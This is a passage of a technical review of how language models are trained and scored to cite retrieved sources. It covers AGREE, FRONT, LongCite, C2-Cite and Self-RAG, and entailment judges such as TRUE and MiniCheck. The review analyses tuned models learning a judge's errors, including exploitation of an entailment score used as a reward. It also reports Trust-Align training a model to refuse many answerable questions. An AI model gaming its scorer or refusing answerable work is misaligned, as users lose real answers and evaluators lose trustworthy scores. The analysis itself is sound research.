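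Tuning had much less effect on correctness. Five of the eight scores moved by half a point or less, and two rose by about two points. Ye and colleagues attribute the similarity to the tuned and prompted models reading the same passages. The exception is Llama 2 on QAMPARI, where the score fell from 21.0 to 17.1. QAMPARI asks for lists, whereas AGREE trains on answers of three to five sentences. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on cited answers written by ChatGPT and saw a larger fall on the same test, from 18.0 to 11.9 for the 13-billion-parameter version. They suspect the list format is the cause, because it differs a lot from their training answers.

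### Where the improvement comes from

Some of the improvement comes from better formatting. Ye and colleagues compared outputs by hand and found that the prompted models often put the citation after the full stop, against the instructions. The prompted models also cited passages that were relevant but did not support the sentence, and added information that no passage contained. Only the last two errors are failures of grounding, and Ye and colleagues do not report how much of the gain comes from fixing each of the three.

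A model can learn to follow a format without any citation training. Huang and colleagues' results for citation F1 (recall and precision combined) give an idea of how far that goes:

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Training on cited answers | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | no | 17.6 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat | no | 53.7 | 17.4 |
| Mistral Instruct | no | 62.2 | 45.7 |
| Llama 2 | yes | 65.6 | 41.2 |

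On ASQA, general instruction tuning closed three quarters of the gap between the base model and the one trained to cite. On ELI5, a newer model of the same size did better with a prompt alone than Llama 2 did with citation training. AGREE started from the chat version of Llama, so its gains came on top of those from instruction tuning. But improvements over a prompted model from 2023 probably overstate how much the same citation training would improve a current model.

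Two further experiments varied AGREE's training data. The first used only the Natural Questions queries, and the second trained Llama 2 on text-bison's selected answers instead of its own. The scores are citation recall:

| Test set | text-bison, one source | text-bison, three sources | Llama 2, one source | Llama 2, three sources | Llama 2, text-bison's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62.3 | 67.9 | 47.4 | 50.5 | 59.1 |
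| StrategyQA | 33.0 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 25.5 | 30.5 |
| ASQA | 56.0 | 65.9 | 44.0 | 50.2 | 58.5 |
| QAMPARI | 43.7 | 60.1 | 33.1 | 40.4 | 52.5 |
| Enterprise | 40.5 | 55.8 | 44.7 | 50.6 | 48.1 |

Ye and colleagues attribute AGREE's gain to the variety of its three data sources, but the results only partly support this. Adding StrategyQA queries to the training data left recall on StrategyQA almost unchanged, while recall on Natural Questions, which both versions had trained on, rose by three to six points. The extra sources also increased the amount of data, since Natural Questions supplied only 2,500 of the 4,500 queries. Huang and colleagues found that citation quality kept rising as they increased the number of examples of a single kind from 2,000 to 8,000, so quantity may also explain some of AGREE's gain.

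Learning from the answers of text-bison, a larger model, helped Llama 2 on four of the five test sets, though Llama 2 still performed worse than text-bison. Despite the weaker protection against drift, its correctness stayed within a point of the self-trained version's on every test that measures correctness. Ye and colleagues prefer self-training partly for legal reasons, since the owner of a proprietary model may restrict what others do with models trained on its outputs.

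Tuning also shortens the prompt. Few-shot prompting used about 2,800 tokens per query, most of them in the worked examples, while the tuned model used 1,210. Adding citations afterwards by support score used only 360 tokens in the language model, which was given no passages, but the 11-billion-parameter entailment model processed another 3,520. The developer tunes the model once, and every query after that uses fewer tokens than few-shot prompting. A newer model that can cite well from an instruction alone would save the same tokens without tuning.

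### Quoting before answering

AGREE's citations point to passages of about 100 words, and readers have to find the supporting words themselves. Huang and colleagues designed their training method, FRONT, to pick out those words for readers. A FRONT model first copies out the parts of the documents that bear on the question, each with its document number, and then writes the cited answer. Unlike AGREE, FRONT puts the evidence before the sentence, so the evidence can influence the wording as well as the choice of citation.

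The cited answers in the training set had no quotes, so ChatGPT extracted them from the cited documents. After fine-tuning on the result, Huang and colleagues added a second stage of preference training, which teaches the model to favour a good answer over a poor one that a weaker model wrote. Both answers follow the same quotes, which pushes the model to keep its answer consistent with what it has quoted. The table gives citation F1 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

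| Training | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cited answers only | 65.6 | 41.2 | 21.4 |
| quotes, then cited answers | 67.4 | 46.2 | 22.5 |
| the same, plus preference training | 73.6 | 56.9 | 24.8 |

Quoting first improved citations slightly on each dataset, and preference training improved them two to three times as much. The ablation didn't include preference training without quotes, so it can't show whether preference training depends on quoting first. Correctness hardly changed. On ELI5, the full system covered 9.2% of the reference claims, compared with 12.5% for a prompted ChatGPT, although its citations were better (56.9 against 48.2).

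Some of the quotes do not come from the documents they name. Human annotators checked the quotes in 50 answers per dataset and gave them an average authenticity score of 0.94 on ASQA, 0.92 on ELI5 and 0.86 on QAMPARI, where 1 means that every quote is genuine. The quotes ChatGPT wrote for the training data scored 0.93, so some training examples already contained false quotes. GopherCite avoided this problem with a decoding rule that allowed only verbatim text. A developer could also catch most false quotes with a simple text search before users see them.

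### Citing single sentences

In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained two open models to cite individual sentences, rather than 100-word passages, from a single text of up to 128,000 tokens. To make each of the 44,600 training examples, a language model wrote a question and answer about a long text. A search using the answer's sentences then found 128-token blocks of the text to cite. The model added citations to those blocks and narrowed each citation to the supporting sentences. The pipeline could discard answers with too few citations because LongCite doesn't teach models to list unsupported statements.

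The same team built the benchmark, LongBench-Cite, which uses GPT-4o as the judge. It gives half marks for partial support and doesn't penalise uncited transitions such as "in summary", so its scores are not comparable with ALCE's. When prompted, Llama 3.1 8B had a citation F1 of 19.7 and GPT-4o had 65.6. LongCite-8B, trained from a model in the same Llama family, reached 72.0. Its citations averaged 85 tokens, compared with 220 for GPT-4o.

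Asking prompted models for citations made their answers worse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.2 for correctness when it only had to answer and 52.1 when it also had to cite. LongCite-8B improved from 67.6 without citations to 71.7 with them. *SelfCite* later raised citation F1 on the same benchmark by up to 5.3 points, using a reward computed by the model itself.

### Giving the citation marker a meaning

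In all these systems the citation is a number, and the same number refers to a different passage in each query. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2-Cite* that models treat these numbers as generic placeholders and so often misuse them. Their method replaces the number with a single special token, represented by the average of the vectors for all the words in the cited passage, so that the citation carries some of the passage's content.

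Choosing a citation becomes a separate step. At each position, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be an ordinary word or a citation. For a citation, the model converts its internal state into a vector *z* and compares it with the averaged passage vectors, which form the rows of a matrix *C*:

*p* = softmax(*C* · *z*)

The result *p* gives a probability for each passage. Training adds three terms to the usual loss: one for picking the right passage (weight 0.2), one for the classifier (0.1), and one that increases attention from later words to earlier citations (0.1). The loss therefore weights citations separately, whereas in AGREE's objective they count only as a few tokens among many.

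On Llama 3 8B, C2-Cite averaged 53.2 for citation F1 across ALCE's three datasets, compared with 50.3 for FRONT, and 24.3 for correctness, compared with 20.7. (The abstract reports these as relative gains of 5.8% and 17.4%.) The two systems learned from different data, so these results don't isolate the effect of the marker. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data as C2-Cite is a better comparison. It averaged only 32.8 for citation F1, lower than the 35.3 that the untuned model reached with a prompt, so training on cited answers can evidently make citations worse. The way the model represented the citation markers made a large difference. When Yu and colleagues gave the markers ordinary vectors again but kept the rest of the method, F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3 to 48.8.

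C2-Cite also found that ordinary fine-tuning on answers with citations produced less correct answers than fine-tuning without them, and suggests that this is because the markers disturb the patterns of normal text. LongCite's result suggests the opposite, but the data and tasks differ too much to say why. C2-Cite's own method raised average correctness from 22.1 with prompting to 24.3, but on QAMPARI correctness fell from 18.6 to 13.8.

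### Whether finer citations are better

A shorter citation is easier for a reader to check, provided it contains enough to support the claim. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested whether models can produce such citations. For the 585 English questions in LongBench-Cite, they divided each source document into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, changing only the size of the citable unit and not the text. They prompted four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters and no special citation training, to cite these chunks.

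Chunks of four to eight sentences, roughly a paragraph, usually gave the best citation F1, and single sentences never did. Across all statements, moving from single sentences to each model's best chunk size raised citation F1 by 18% to 59% and changed correctness by −2.3% to +4.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that splitting text into single sentences cuts links that a claim depends on, such as the link between a pronoun and the name it stands for.

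The study may overstate the harm of citing in small chunks, because its precision measure counts a chunk as relevant if any part of it is. If a model cites eight sentences in a row and only one is relevant, precision is one in eight when each sentence is a separate citation, but perfect when all eight form a single chunk. Wang and colleagues reply that recall has no such bias, because it depends only on the combined cited text, and that recall also tends to peak below the largest chunk size. That is good evidence against very large chunks, but it is less useful for judging how much of the rise in scores from single sentences to paragraphs is real, since much of that rise comes from precision. For the 120-billion-parameter model, on statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, precision went from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with sixteen-sentence ones.

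Wang and colleagues control for the amount of cited text by comparing only statements that cite similar totals, which creates another difficulty. Among statements by Llama 70B that cite 8 to 15 sentences, F1 was 0.372 with single sentences and 0.667 with chunks of eight. With chunks of eight, a statement falls in this group if it cites exactly one chunk, and 1,077 statements did. With single sentences, the model had to select at least eight separately, and it did so for only 339 statements. Those 339 statements probably make broader claims that are harder to support.

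Another test avoids this problem because it compares all statements. Wang and colleagues chose the best chunk size for each of the four datasets using half the questions, then applied it to the other half. This improved F1 by 16% to 30% over single sentences, though with the same lenient measure of precision. The case for paragraphs is therefore reasonable for prompted models, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

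The study did not test models trained to cite sentences, and LongCite's rise from 19.7 to 72.0 suggests that training can remove much of the difficulty. It also did not measure how long people take to check citations of different lengths. While annotating a sample of 200 statements, Wang and colleagues had the impression that they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and had to search for the relevant part in citations of sixteen or more. FRONT's format partly avoids the choice between short and long citations, since it gives both a quote and the document around it.

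### What developers disclose

Some commercial developers also describe part of how they train models to cite. PleIAs, a French company, offers two very small models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, that support their statements with literal quotes. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) report in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* that the company taught the models to do this in "mid-training", a stage between general pre-training and final fine-tuning. It used a large synthetic dataset that imitates retrieval from openly licensed texts in many languages.

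Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes how the company built a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses. A main selling point is that the model grounds its answers in retrieved documents. Cohere trained six specialist models, including one for retrieval-augmented generation, and merged their weights into a single model. It then repeated the process with reinforcement learning. The report's overview of this second round mentions automatically checkable rewards for maths and code, and preference pairs for safety and multilingual work, but gives no example for retrieval.

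*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's LoRA adapters for Granite 3.2 8B, each trained for one task. The citation adapter takes a finished answer and the source passages, and links each sentence of the answer to any source sentences that support it. Another adapter estimates how likely each sentence is to be a hallucination. In AGREE, one model does both jobs as it answers, though Ye and colleagues suggested a separate, general-purpose grounding model as future work.

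An adapter that adds citations to finished text can work with any model's answers. It cannot make those answers less correct, whereas training a model to cite sometimes does. But it also cannot make the model stay closer to its sources. If no passage supports a sentence, the adapter can only leave that sentence uncited.

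## Errors of the entailment model in training and in scoring

AGREE's citation scores all come from TRUE, the entailment model that also labelled AGREE's training data. If TRUE wrongly labels a certain kind of sentence as supported, sentences of that kind enter the training data with citations, and the tuned model writes more of them. TRUE then labels these as supported too, so the score goes up although the support has not improved.

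Gao and colleagues list the six datasets used to train TRUE, a version of the language model T5. SNLI, MNLI and SciTail contain pairs of texts labelled for entailment. FEVER and VitaminC contain claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. FEVER also supplied 1,000 of AGREE's 4,500 training queries, so TRUE may label answers to those queries more accurately than the rest. None of AGREE's test questions come from FEVER, so this doesn't inflate its results.

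The name comes from *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), which compared 12 automatic methods on 11 datasets with human labels. The best single method, an 11-billion-parameter T5, had an average ROC AUC of 81.5, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen supported text above a randomly chosen unsupported one about 81.5% of the time. This figure does not apply to AGREE's classifier, because the T5 tested in *TRUE* was a different model trained on another dataset (Adversarial NLI). AGREE's classifier cannot be tested fairly on the same benchmark because three of the 11 datasets are now part of its training data.

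### Whether a tuned model learns the judge's mistakes

A model can learn TRUE's errors through fine-tuning only if they follow a pattern, and some do. Honovich and colleagues examined 180 difficult cases by hand and found 21 in which a method had missed a subtle inconsistency. In one, the source described "philately" as the English version of a French word coined by Georges Herpin, but the generated sentence called "philately" itself a French word. All three of the best methods accepted it. A classifier with this weakness would attach a citation to such a sentence during labelling, leave it off the unsupported list, and count it as supported in the final score.

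Ye and colleagues report no human ratings of AGREE's answers. They rely on ALCE's human evaluation, in which TRUE matched the annotators on 85.1% of citation recall judgements. Gao and colleagues had the annotators rate answers from ChatGPT, from ChatGPT when TRUE selected the best of four answers, and from the open model Vicuna-13B.

TRUE rejected 82.3% of the sentences whose citations the annotators found insufficient, and 84.2% of the sentences it rejected had insufficient citations. Let *u* be the share of all sentences with insufficient citations. TRUE then wrongly accepted 0.177*u* of all sentences and wrongly rejected (0.823/0.842 − 0.823)*u*, or about 0.154*u*. These two shares add up to its 14.9% error rate, so *u* is about 0.45. TRUE therefore accepted about 18% of the sentences with insufficient citations and rejected about 13% of those with sufficient ones.

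Out of 100 sentences, the entailment model wrongly accepts about eight and wrongly rejects about seven. These errors almost cancel, so its totals for ChatGPT and Vicuna are within two points of the human ones, even though it misjudges about one sentence in seven.

The errors of TRUE, the entailment model, no longer cancel out once TRUE helps to choose the answers. When TRUE was used to pick the best of four ChatGPT answers, measured citation recall on ASQA rose by 8.6 points, but annotators confirmed only 4.6 points of that gain. On ELI5, they confirmed nearly nine tenths of the measured gain.

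None of these systems was fine-tuned on TRUE's labels, so the evaluation doesn't show how much of AGREE's gain is real. The inflation could be larger for AGREE, because training changes every answer the model writes. It could also be smaller, because AGREE's tuned model writes new answers and benefits only from errors regular enough to learn, while best-of-four selection benefits from any error TRUE makes in favor of the answers being scored.

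If AGREE's scores were inflated by four points, as in the ASQA experiment, most of text-bison's 18.6-point gain on ASQA would remain, as would nearly all of its 37.4-point gain on QAMPARI. But the same inflation could account for most of Llama 2's 4.9-point gain on StrategyQA.

### From errors to citations, flags and scores

TRUE labels a passage as either supporting a whole sentence or not, with no label for partial support. Suppose a model writes that the imaginary Tarnbeck railway closed in 1952 and that its last train ran on a Saturday, and a passage gives only the year. AGREE's training data would normally give this sentence no citation and list it as unsupported. The model then learns to omit a citation that would have helped the reader, and to flag a whole sentence when only half of it lacks a source. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this may make adapted models favour citations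 that give full support.

TRUE's inability to recognise partial support affects only citation precision scores. Human judges also require full support when they score citation recall, so a recall score of zero for the railway sentence is correct. But the annotators agreed with only 66.1% of ALCE's verdicts that a citation was irrelevant. Gao and colleagues attribute these errors to TRUE's failure to recognise partial support.

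A different problem arises from how AGREE uses TRUE. AGREE tests each passage separately, so when a sentence needs evidence from two passages, as the lighthouse sentence does, neither passes the test, and the model learns to flag a statement that its sources fully support. ALCE would accept the sentence if the model cited both passages, so this error lowers AGREE's reported recall.

Long inputs affect scoring more than labelling. TRUE reads one passage of about 100 words during labelling, but during scoring it may have to read three joined together. The three best methods that Honovich and colleagues tested all became less accurate when the source was longer than 200 tokens (counted roughly as words), although the T5 model still did fairly well on texts of more than 500. *ALiiCE* (2024), which proposes an alternative to ALCE's scoring, gives an example in which the joined passages exceeded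 the classifier's input limit. If only the third passage gives the year the railway closed, and the software cuts that passage off, a properly cited sentence scores zero. This can't have affected AGREE's labels. It may slightly widen AGREE's lead over the prompted baselines, since they can cite several passages for a sentence and AGREE's training examples never do.

Some sentences are also unclear out of context. For example, an answer about the railway might contain the sentence "It closed in 1952", which TRUE receives without the question or the sentence before it. TRUE might reject a passage about the railway because nothing links "it" to a railway, or accept one about a quarry that closed in the same year. In training, the first error teaches the model to flag a supported sentence, and the second teaches it to cite the wrong passage. In scoring, the first lowers recall and the second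 raises it. ALCE's annotators saw the question, so some of their disagreements with TRUE may come from such sentences.

This last problem may matter less than expected. *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of small models for checking support, used GPT-4 to rewrite claims from seven datasets so that they made sense on their own. The rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but none of the eight checkers tested became more accurate on average. A claim and the document it is paired with are usually about the same thing, so a checker can infer what "it" refers to. A search engine has to find the document first, so it benefits less from this overlap, and according to the study, rewriting should still matter for search.

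### Scoring the parts of a sentence separately

ALCE treats a sentence as a single claim even if its citations appear in different places. For example, "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" might cite passage 1 after "glass" and passage 2 after "plastic". If passage 1 mentions both materials and passage 2 mentions only plastic, ALCE counts passage 2 as irrelevant, because passage 1 supports the whole sentence on its own and passage 2 doesn't. But passage 2 is a reasonable citation for the word it follows. *ALiiCE* reports the same error in an answer that GPT-3.5 wrote to a question from ASQA.

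ALiiCE avoids the error by splitting the sentence into separate claims. A grammatical parser finds the words that belong to each group of citations and builds a claim from them, such as "Cups can be made of plastic". TRUE then checks each claim against its own citations. The table compares the two methods on ASQA answers with citations in the middle of a sentence. Each model received five passages.

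| Model | Recall, whole sentences | Recall, separate claims | Precision, whole sentences | Precision, separate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.4 | 75.4 | 67.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 66.1 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.3 | 56.9 | 57.9 | 64.3 |

Checking each claim separately raises precision by six to ten points, so scoring whole sentences penalises a fair number of good citations. Recall falls by three to seven points, probably because ALCE pools all the citations in a sentence, so a passage cited for the first half can make up for a bad citation in the second.

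The parser sometimes garbles a claim. It turned part of a sentence about the signs of fetal death into "Other radiological signs of fetal death include gas Deuel's halo sign", with a stray "gas". But when the researchers had GPT-3.5 repair the claims, TRUE's verdict changed for fewer than 1% of them. Agreement with human annotators on ASQA had a kappa of 0.71 for recall and 0.62 for precision. These figures are not directly comparable with ALCE's 0.698 and 0.525, which come from different answers and annotators.

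ALiiCE would probably change AGREE's scores very little, since AGREE puts its citations at the end of the sentence. ALiiCE also still depends on TRUE, so it corrects the unit of scoring but does not remove the circularity.

### Newer support checkers

MiniCheck introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for comparing support checkers. It combines ten datasets in which people labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Most of the claims come from language models. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing gets 50%.

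One of the checkers, T5-NLI-Mixed, appears to be the version of TRUE that ALCE and AGREE use, since the two have the same size and origin and nearly the same name. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

| Claims | T5-NLI-Mixed (11 billion parameters) | MiniCheck-FT5 (770 million) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 52.3 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Dialogue summaries (MeetB) | 55.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
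| Wikipedia sentences with citations (WiCE) | 55.3 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 55.6 | 59.0 | 59.2 |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 61.8 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| Answers checked against evidence found later (REVEAL) | 87.2 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 61.0 | 74.7 | 75.3 |

An average of 61.0% is far below TRUE's roughly 85% on the same measure in ALCE's human evaluation. This is partly because ALCE's task is easier. Its passages are short, and a sentence without a citation counts as unsupported without being checked by TRUE. TRUE also did well on REVEAL. Its accuracy evidently depends heavily on the material, so good agreement on ASQA and ELI5 doesn't guarantee good agreement on another corpus, such as the customer-support documents in AGREE's Enterprise test.

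MiniCheck-FT5 does much better with about a fourteenth of the parameters. Its advantage comes from training data made for claims that contain several facts, or that can only be supported by combining several sentences. One summary in the benchmark says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the source disagreed about labour but agreed about weather, so the summary is mostly right but unsupported.

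To create training examples of this sort, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to split a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish it only in combination, then a document containing all of these sentences. For example, if the fact is that the Tarnbeck railway ran for 63 years, the two sentences could give its opening and closing years, 1889 and 1952. Removing one of these sentences leaves a very similar document that no longer supports the claim. A second method starts from real documents and deletes sentences one at a time. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from Adversarial NLI.

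Checking the benchmark's 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5, $7.39 with T5-NLI-Mixed and $107 with GPT-4. A developer could easily afford to recheck all of AGREE's training data with MiniCheck-FT5.

The study also found that most checkers return scores near 0 or 1. If TRUE does too, few sentences have a best score between 0.5 and 0.7, the band AGREE leaves unlabelled, and moving AGREE's thresholds would do little to correct its labels.

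These results are from 2024, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4 and the other large models in the comparison. The results show that TRUE was already a weak judge by that year's standards, but not how accurate the best judges are in 2026. Developers can test current models on the same benchmark, which has a public leaderboard. A perfect score may be impossible because human labels also contain mistakes. Honovich and colleagues found wrong labels in 10 of 100 randomly chosen examples from their own datasets, and in 35 of the 80 examples that their three best methods all got wrong.

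A more accurate checker would still leave some problems unsolved. LLM-AggreFact doesn't test whether a checker can combine evidence from separate documents, and MiniCheck assumes that a single document is enough. Every model scored poorly on ExpertQA, with none above 60%.

Using a large language model as the judge can also reintroduce the circularity if the same model wrote the training answers or is one of the systems being tested. In LongCite's benchmark, GPT-4o judged its own citations as well as those of other models. LongCite-8B still scored higher than GPT-4o, so any bias GPT-4o had towards its own citations was too small to change that result. MiniCheck and GPT-4 are also not fully independent of each other as judges, since GPT-4 helped to write and label MiniCheck's training data.

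### Testing a gain with a different judge

The simplest test would be to rescore the answers that AGREE and its baselines have already produced, using a checker that had no part in the labelling. The important measure is the difference between the tuned and the prompted model, because a stricter checker may lower both scores whether or not the original evaluation was circular. If text-bison's 18.6-point gain on ASQA shrank to about ten points under MiniCheck, in the same proportion as ChatGPT's gain shrank when people did the rating, nearly half of the original gain would seem to reflect agreement with TRUE.

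A more informative experiment would label the same sampled answers twice, once with TRUE and once with another checker, and train a model on each set. Both checkers would then score both models. If each model scores best under the checker that labelled its training data, the models have learned the checkers' biases. If both models beat the prompted baseline by similar margins under either checker, the improvement is probably real.

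Two automatic checkers can still make the same errors, so some human ratings are necessary, though not many. Rating 300 sentences from each system is enough to confirm a 15-point gain in citation recall, but not a five-point gain. The difference in recall between the systems has a standard error of about four points, or somewhat more because sentences from the same answer tend to be alike.

Huang and colleagues' FRONT offers some indirect evidence, because it did not use TRUE to prepare its training answers. Llama 2 trained on these answers still beat the prompted chat version on ASQA by about 12 points of citation F1. Training on cited answers can therefore improve citations, as measured by an entailment model that did not label them. It is still unknown how much of AGREE's gain would remain if it were measured this way. This matters more when a developer uses the entailment model's score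 as a reward, because the language model then has many more chances to exploit errors in that score.

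## Teaching a model to list its unsupported statements

When one of AGREE's training answers lists a sentence as unsupported, this means only that TRUE, the entailment model, found no support for it in the five passages the language model was given. Another Wikipedia passage, such as the one the retriever ranked sixth, may well support it. The flag doesn't indicate the language model's confidence, which the pipeline never measures. A sentence that a passage contradicts gets the same flag as one that no passage mentions.

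Unsupported claims are often true. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a language model worked on 64 synthetic cases that required it to look up evidence with a tool. An automatic rule caught 21 claims the model had made without looking up evidence, and added the missing lookups. Ten of the claims were wrong and 11 were right by accident, so treating every flagged claim as an error would have meant discarding 11 correct ones.

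Ye and colleagues kept unsupported sentences in the training answers so that the model can write more freely, using its parametric knowledge when the retrieved passages lack the needed information, and so that its unsupported statements can guide the search for further evidence. A model trained only on fully supported answers would learn to leave out anything the first search didn't find.

### The Wadlow example

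The earlier question about whether Robert Wadlow could have seen the bald spot of Frankenstein's monster from above illustrates both reasons. The base model supplied Wadlow's height from its weights, and the pipeline flagged the sentence that gave it. That sentence is a better search query than the question, because an encyclopedia is likely to include a famous man's height but not whether he could look down on a fictional character.

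The answer opens with the conclusion that he could, which has neither a citation nor a flag. This conclusion depends on the other three sentences, including the flagged one about Wadlow's height. Without a source for his height, there is no support for the claim that Wadlow was taller than the monster, so the conclusion should be flagged too.

The answer also combines details from different versions of the monster. The first cited passage describes the bald monster in the 2004 film *Van Helsing*, while the second gives the height of John Bloom, who played the monster in *Dracula vs. Frankenstein*. No sentence-level label can catch this flaw, because each sentence has a passage that supports it.

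Fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce this gap. Many of the training queries come from StrategyQA and ask for a yes or no, so many training answers probably open with a conclusion like this one. If TRUE often scored such sentences between AGREE's two thresholds, the model may have learned that an opening conclusion needs neither a citation nor a flag. That would be a problem, since the conclusion is what the user asked for. A developer could avoid it by flagging every uncited sentence, but this would also flag some that do have support.

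### Whether the model judges support

Ye and colleagues describe the adapted model as grounding its own claims. If it judges support at all, it does so when it decides whether to end a sentence with a citation. The list of unsupported statements comes after the citations, so to produce it the model only has to copy the sentences that have no bracketed number, which a few lines of code could also do. Sentences like the Wadlow conclusion are an exception, because the model can't handle them just by copying, but they are probably rare.

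The paper doesn't report how accurate the flags are or include an ablation without them. Its experiments vary the training queries, the model that wrote the training answers and the use of the retrieval loop, but every tuned model learned to write the list.

The published citation scores do allow a rough estimate. AGREE's training answers never cite more than one passage for a sentence, so suppose that the tuned model doesn't either. Citation recall is then the share of all sentences with a valid citation, and citation precision is the share of cited sentences whose citation is valid. Dividing recall by precision gives the share of sentences that have a citation at all. For text-bison without the retrieval loop, this gives:

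| Test set | Valid citation | Invalid citation | No citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| StrategyQA | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| ASQA | 66% | 28% | 7% |
| QAMPARI | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Enterprise | 56% | 27% | 17% |

(The figures are approximate, because ALCE averages its scores over answers, and rounding means that a row may not add up to 100%.)

On ASQA, about 34% of sentences had no valid citation, but only about 7% had no citation at all. If the list contains only uncited sentences, it covered at most about a fifth of those without a valid citation. Another of the five passages may support some of the sentences with invalid citations, in which case the model cited the wrong passage but was right not to flag them. Even so, the tuned model seems to cite too readily, and readers shouldn't assume that an unflagged sentence is supported.

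A direct test needs a sample of answers and a judge other than TRUE, preferably a person, who reads each sentence alongside all five passages. If *F* is the set of flagged sentences and *N* is the set of sentences that the passages do not support, then

- flag precision = |*F* ∩ *N*| / |*F*|
- flag recall = |*F* ∩ *N*| / |*N*|

In the Wadlow example, *F* contains the sentence about his height, and *N* contains that sentence and the conclusion, so flag precision is 1 and flag recall is 1/2. As with citations, neither number is enough on its own. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found that scoring models' claims by precision alone favoured systems that wrote less, and that adding a measure of coverage changed the ranking of the systems in all three languages tested.

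A researcher could test whether the model judges support by removing the citations from a finished answer and asking the model to list the unsupported statements again. If the list got much worse, the model had been relying on missing citations to identify those statements.

### Support labels within the answer

A model will find it harder to copy its support labels from the citations if it has to label every sentence. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added such labels to a model's vocabulary as special tokens. After using a passage to write a sentence, the model labels the sentence as fully supported, partially supported or not supported by that passage. "Partially supported" would suit the earlier railway sentence about lorries and lost traffic, which AGREE's thresholds left unmarked.

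GPT-4 provided the first labels. Asai and colleagues checked 20 of its support labels themselves and agreed with 18, but a sample of 20 is too small to rule out a much higher error rate. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on about 11,000 GPT-4 labels, and it matched GPT-4 on 93.5% of held-out cases. The critic added labels to about 146,000 training examples, and the final model learned to write the text and the labels together.

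When answering, Self-RAG writes a candidate sentence for each of several passages in parallel and computes a support score for each:

*s* = (*p*(full) + 0.5 · *p*(partial)) / (*p*(full) + *p*(partial) + *p*(none))

Here *p* is the probability the model gives each label. The score helps determine which candidate is chosen, along with relevance, usefulness and the probability of the text itself. The support label can therefore change which sentence the user sees, whereas AGREE's list comes after the answer and cannot change that answer.

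The labels carry some useful information. When Asai and colleagues removed the support score from the selection step, results on a sample of 150 ASQA questions got worse. Giving the score more weight raised citation precision but made the text less fluent. In a small human evaluation, annotators mostly agreed with the labels.

Self-RAG, built on Llama 2 13B, reached a citation recall of 71.3 on ASQA, compared with 50.2 for AGREE's tuned Llama 2 13B without the retrieval loop. Self-RAG had an advantage in this comparison because its training data, unlike AGREE's, included ASQA questions.

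Self-RAG's training discourages statements based only on parametric knowledge, which AGREE allows and then flags. Asai and colleagues checked whether each model's correct answers appeared in the retrieved passages. The answer was missing in 15% to 20% of cases for the ordinary instruction-tuned models, but in only 2% for Self-RAG. Both Self-RAG and AGREE give contradicted and unmentioned statements the same label.

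### Refusing to answer

A model can also decline to answer when its passages are insufficient. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, introduced a training method for this called Trust-Align. It treats a question as answerable if the passages support at least one claim in the reference answer. The researchers created unanswerable questions by pairing questions with passages that resemble the right ones but don't contain the answer.

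Trust-Align uses preference training on 19,000 pairs of responses. The preferred response is a cited answer that GPT-4 assembled from the reference claims, or a fixed refusal if the question is unanswerable. The rejected responses come from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and contain mistakes such as bad citations, answers without evidence and needless refusals.

Song and colleagues report how often each model answered, together with F1 scores for answering and refusing. From these figures one can work out how Llama 3 8B behaved after the training:

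| Test set | Answerable questions | Share of these refused | Unanswerable questions | Share of these refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 610 | 32% | 338 | 65% |
| QAMPARI | 295 | 50% | 705 | 89% |
| ELI5 | 207 | 65% | 793 | 90% |

The same model trained with FRONT, which has no refusal examples, refused at most 1% of all questions on any of the three. Trust-Align taught the model to refuse, and to do so more often when the evidence was missing, but it also made the model refuse many questions it could have answered. These made up nearly half of its refusals on ASQA, partly because a question counts as answerable even when the passages cover only one of several reference claims.

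Trust-Align also improved citations, with a citation F1 of 88.3 on ASQA, compared with 66.1 for FRONT. When Song and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from the training data, the model answered every question and still scored 81.4, so most of this gain doesn't depend on refusing. They also retested the 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG. It answered every ASQA question, so its support labels evidently didn't stop it from answering without evidence. Its citation F1 was 63.5 on ASQA but only 20.0 on QAMPARI and 13.8 on ELI5.

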